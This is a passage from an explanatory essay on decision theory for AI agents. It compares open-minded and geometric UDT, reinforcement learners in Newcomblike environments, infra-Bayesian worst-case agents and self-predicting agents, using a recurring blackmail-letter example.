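Macé and colleagues show that no approach can always both follow the best policy by the revised prior and avoid this kind of exploitation. They describe a version that ignores a new possibility whenever considering it would let others exploit the agent. If the revised probability is 50%, Alice loses 5 on average with this version instead of 1. They prefer to accept some exploitation, but note that an open-minded agent might sometimes want to make itself closed-minded, for instance because a fixed policy would be easier for others to predict.

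They don't say how an agent should choose its prior. The refuser at the start of this section had thought of unresponsive blackmailers and only misjudged how common they were, so becoming aware of new possibilities wouldn't help it. One of the people who proposed open-mindedness has since explained, in a comment on Demski's *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (2024), that an agent may also revise its prior after reflecting on how to set priors. The refuser could then correct its estimate of 1 in 10,000 if it decided that it had used a bad method to reach it, but not merely because it had received more letters than it expected.

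Demski describes a case in which a fixed prior looks unattractive. A predictor tosses a coin for counterfactual mugging, it lands heads, and the agent pays him $100. A week later he returns and makes the same request based on the same toss. The prior still gives heads and tails equal probability, so the agent makes the same calculation and pays again. If he returns every week, the agent will pay $5,200 a year, although it has known since the first week how the coin landed.

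Demski's later *Geometric UDT* (2025) applies the Nash bargaining solution inside a single agent, treating the hypotheses in its prior as the bargaining parties. The default is whatever an agent that updates would do. The agent considers the policies that improve on this default under every hypothesis and chooses the one with the largest product of gains.

The blackmailed agent's default is to pay. If it treats the two possible shares of unresponsive blackmailers as separate hypotheses, refusing gains 900 under one and loses 9,000 under the other. Because refusing isn't an improvement under both, the agent pays, however unlikely it thinks the higher share is. If it instead treats the mixture of 95% and 5% as a single hypothesis, refusing gains 405 on average, so it refuses. The agent must therefore decide how to divide its prior into hypotheses as well as what probabilities to give them.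 *Geometric UDT* also has trouble if whatever is good under one hypothesis is equally bad under another, because no policy can then gain under both.

### What reinforcement learners settle on

An agent might be able to learn a good policy from the results of its acts, without an accurate prior. In reinforcement learning, a program tries various acts, receives rewards, and gradually shifts toward the acts that bring more. A value-based learner does this by estimating how much reward each act leads to in each situation. With enough trials, such learners can find the best policy in a fixed environment.

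In *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (2021), Bell, Linsefors and colleagues studied environments that also respond to the learner's policy. Their example is a self-driving car that chooses at random each day whether to drive carefully or aggressively. Other drivers don't know which it has chosen, so they treat it the same either way, and careful driving does better because it causes fewer accidents. But if these cars are known to always drive carefully, other drivers will cut in front of them more often. The cars will take longer to arrive, and careful driving will prevent fewer accidents than it did when the choice was random.

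Their main result uses ratifiability, an idea from philosophy. A policy π is ratifiable if every act it might choose is the best available, given that the agent has that policy. Formally, let q(a | s, π) be the agent's expected future reward if it does act a in situation s and otherwise follows π. Every act that π takes in s with a probability above zero must have the highest q of any act available in s.

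Bell and colleagues prove that, under two conditions, a value-based learner can settle only on a ratifiable policy. Its estimates must become accurate if its policy settles down, and it must eventually choose the acts with the highest estimates. If the learner settled on a policy under which some other act did better, its estimates would eventually reflect this, and it would change its policy. The result covers only situations that the learner keeps encountering.

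In their version of Newcomb's problem, the learner takes one box with probability p, and the predictor puts 10 in the opaque box with the same probability. The transparent box always contains 5.

| Choice | Average reward | Reward if the learner always chooses this |
|---|---|---|
| One box | 10p | 10 |
| Both boxes | 10p + 5 | 5 |

Taking both boxes brings 5 more whatever p is, so the only ratifiable policy is always to take both, and the learner can't settle on the better policy of always taking one. This result depends on what the predictor forecasts. If he can foresee each individual choice, including any the learner makes at random as an experiment, taking one box brings a higher reward each time, and the learner will discover this.

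A learner may also never settle on a policy. In Death in Damascus, a traveller must choose between two cities, and Death waits in the one where he predicts the traveller will be. If Death can predict the traveller's policy but not how a coin will land, the traveller should choose by tossing a coin. Tossing the coin is also the only ratifiable policy. But a learner that nearly always does whatever currently looks best can't settle on it, because whichever city it prefers soon starts to look worse. Bell and colleagues prove that at least one ratifiable policy exists whenever the environment responds smoothly to changes in the policy, and that some learners almost certainly never reach one.

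Their analysis covers only fairly simple learners. They also expect most real environments to respond only partly to a learner's policy, which should make ordinary learning less misleading than it is in these examples.

### A learner that receives blackmail letters

Mechanical blackmail fits Bell and colleagues' model, though they don't study threats in the sense used here. Suppose the blackmailer runs a copy of the learner once to see whether it would pay, and sends a letter if the copy pays. If the learner pays with probability q, the letter arrives with probability q. Once it arrives, paying loses 1,000 and refusing loses 1,000,000, whatever q is. So as long as letters keep coming, the only ratifiable response is to pay.

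A learner that always refused would receive no letters, and the theorem allows it to go on refusing. But learners have to experiment to find out what their acts lead to. If this one sometimes pays as an experiment, letters will come, and its estimates will then favour paying. Its average loss per encounter is

q × (q × 1,000 + (1 − q) × 1,000,000)

| Probability of paying when a letter comes | Average loss per encounter |
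|---|---|
| 100% | 1,000 |
| 50% | 250,250 |
| 5% | about 47,500 |
| 0.1% | 999 |
| 0% | 0 |

To do better than an agent that always pays, the learner must pay less often than about 1 time in 999. If it began by paying and changed its policy gradually, it would suffer much heavier losses before reaching the best policy.

A learner could avoid this by comparing whole policies, for example by always refusing for a long period and then always paying for another. Bell and colleagues mention earlier work on learners that assign values to policies instead of acts and usually end up with the best policy they compare. This works with blackmail only if the blackmailers notice each change of policy.

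Finding out what share of blackmailers are unresponsive would also be expensive. If the share were 1 in 100, an agent that refuses to pay would have only a 5% chance of getting through 300 encounters without a letter, so doing so would be good evidence that the share is lower. But if the share really is 1 in 100, the agent should expect to lose 3,000,000 during the test, compared with 300,000 if it had paid every time. Few agents will meet 300 potential blackmailers anyway.

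### Planning for the worst case

An agent that can't find reliable probabilities might try to do without them. Infra-Bayesianism, a theory that Vanessa Kosoy and others have developed since 2020, lets an agent keep a set of hypotheses without assigning probabilities to them. It then chooses the policy whose expected reward is highest under the hypothesis that is worst for that policy:

value of π = the minimum, over all hypotheses h in the set, of E(U | π, h)

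The agent can still use ordinary probabilities where it has good reason to trust them. It also learns from observations in a way that has something in common with updatelessness. When an observation rules out some possible futures, the agent records what its policy would have earned in them and includes this in its later calculations, which keeps its later choices consistent with its original plan.

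*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) implements a small infra-Bayesian agent and compares it with Bayesian learners, which average over hypotheses. In the main learning experiment, the agent repeatedly chose between two levers, one that gave a reward 70% of the time and one that gave it 30% of the time. In risky worlds, the better lever also had a small chance of causing a loss of 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent did not assign a probability to being in a risky world. The shortfall in the table is how much less the agent could expect to earn than one that knew which world it was in.

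| True chance of a risky world | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian with a prior of 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian with a prior of 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian with a prior of 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

The infra-Bayesian agent did as well as a Bayesian with the right prior when most worlds were risky, and far better than one with the wrong prior. When most worlds were safe, its caution made its median shortfall about a hundred times as large as the Bayesian's.

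Aryal and colleagues also tested the agent on Newcomb's problem, with $1 in the transparent box and $10 at stake in the opaque one. The agent took only the opaque box when the predictor was right more than 55% of the time, which is the best policy. But they had told it the rewards and the predictor's accuracy, so it had nothing to learn. The result shows that, like an updateless agent, it can choose well between policies when it knows how others will respond to them. Their program handles only problems with few possible outcomes and few hypotheses, where the situation stays the same from one choice to the next.

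None of their experiments involves a threat. If such an agent thought that the share of unresponsive blackmailers was between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100, refusing would lose 10,000 in the worst case and paying would lose 1,000, so it would pay. Every responsive blackmailer could foresee this and threaten the agent. If the agent instead ruled out shares above 1 in 2,000, refusing would lose at most 500, so it would refuse. The agent no longer needs a probability for each share, but its policy depends on which shares it considers just as much as it would have depended on those probabilities.

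### Agents that predict themselves

Another approach is to choose a prior so broad that it is certain to include the truth. Bayesian agents can learn to predict well if their prior gives the true hypothesis a probability above zero, a condition called a grain of truth. The refuser that assigned zero probability to a share of 1 in 100 didn't meet this condition.

This condition is hard to meet when agents are learning about one another. Suppose two players each have a list of policies that the other might follow. The first player works out her best policy given her list, but that policy may not be on the second player's list. If he adds it, his own best policy may change to one that isn't on her list. She then has to add that one, which may change her best policy again, and so on.

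*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) constructs a prior that avoids this circle. The prior covers every universe a computer program could describe and gives more probability to those with shorter descriptions. The paper proves that an agent can use it to make consistent predictions about universes containing other agents that use the same method.

Their agents also predict their own actions. They consider whole universes that include themselves, whereas an ordinary reinforcement learner treats its policy as separate from the environment. What these agents learn about their own behaviour can therefore be evidence about others' behaviour, and vice versa. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, such an agent expects its twin to do whatever it does, so it cooperates, as an EDT agent would.

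This also gives one answer to how much dependence to expect between agents that aren't exact copies. A universe containing two similar agents has a shorter description than one containing two unrelated agents, because the description can reuse much of the same program for both. A prior that favours short descriptions therefore makes some similarity likely. Meulemans and colleagues prove that such a prior always implies a positive link between the agent's policy and its environment, though the link might be too weak to affect a choice.

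They also prove that, if the agents' priors contain a grain of truth, the agents come close to a state in which each one's policy is best by its own beliefs. These theorems are about idealised agents, and no real computer could consider every computable universe.

Meulemans and colleagues introduce their theory with the twin prisoner's dilemma, which contains no threat. An agent that updates on a blackmail letter and then follows EDT would presumably pay, for the same reason as the EDT agents in earlier sections. A good prior might not correct this, because the guarantee of accurate prediction covers only what the agent goes on to observe given what it actually does. An agent that always paid would learn to predict the letters correctly, but it could still be wrong about how many it would have received if it had refused, because it would never have tried refusing.
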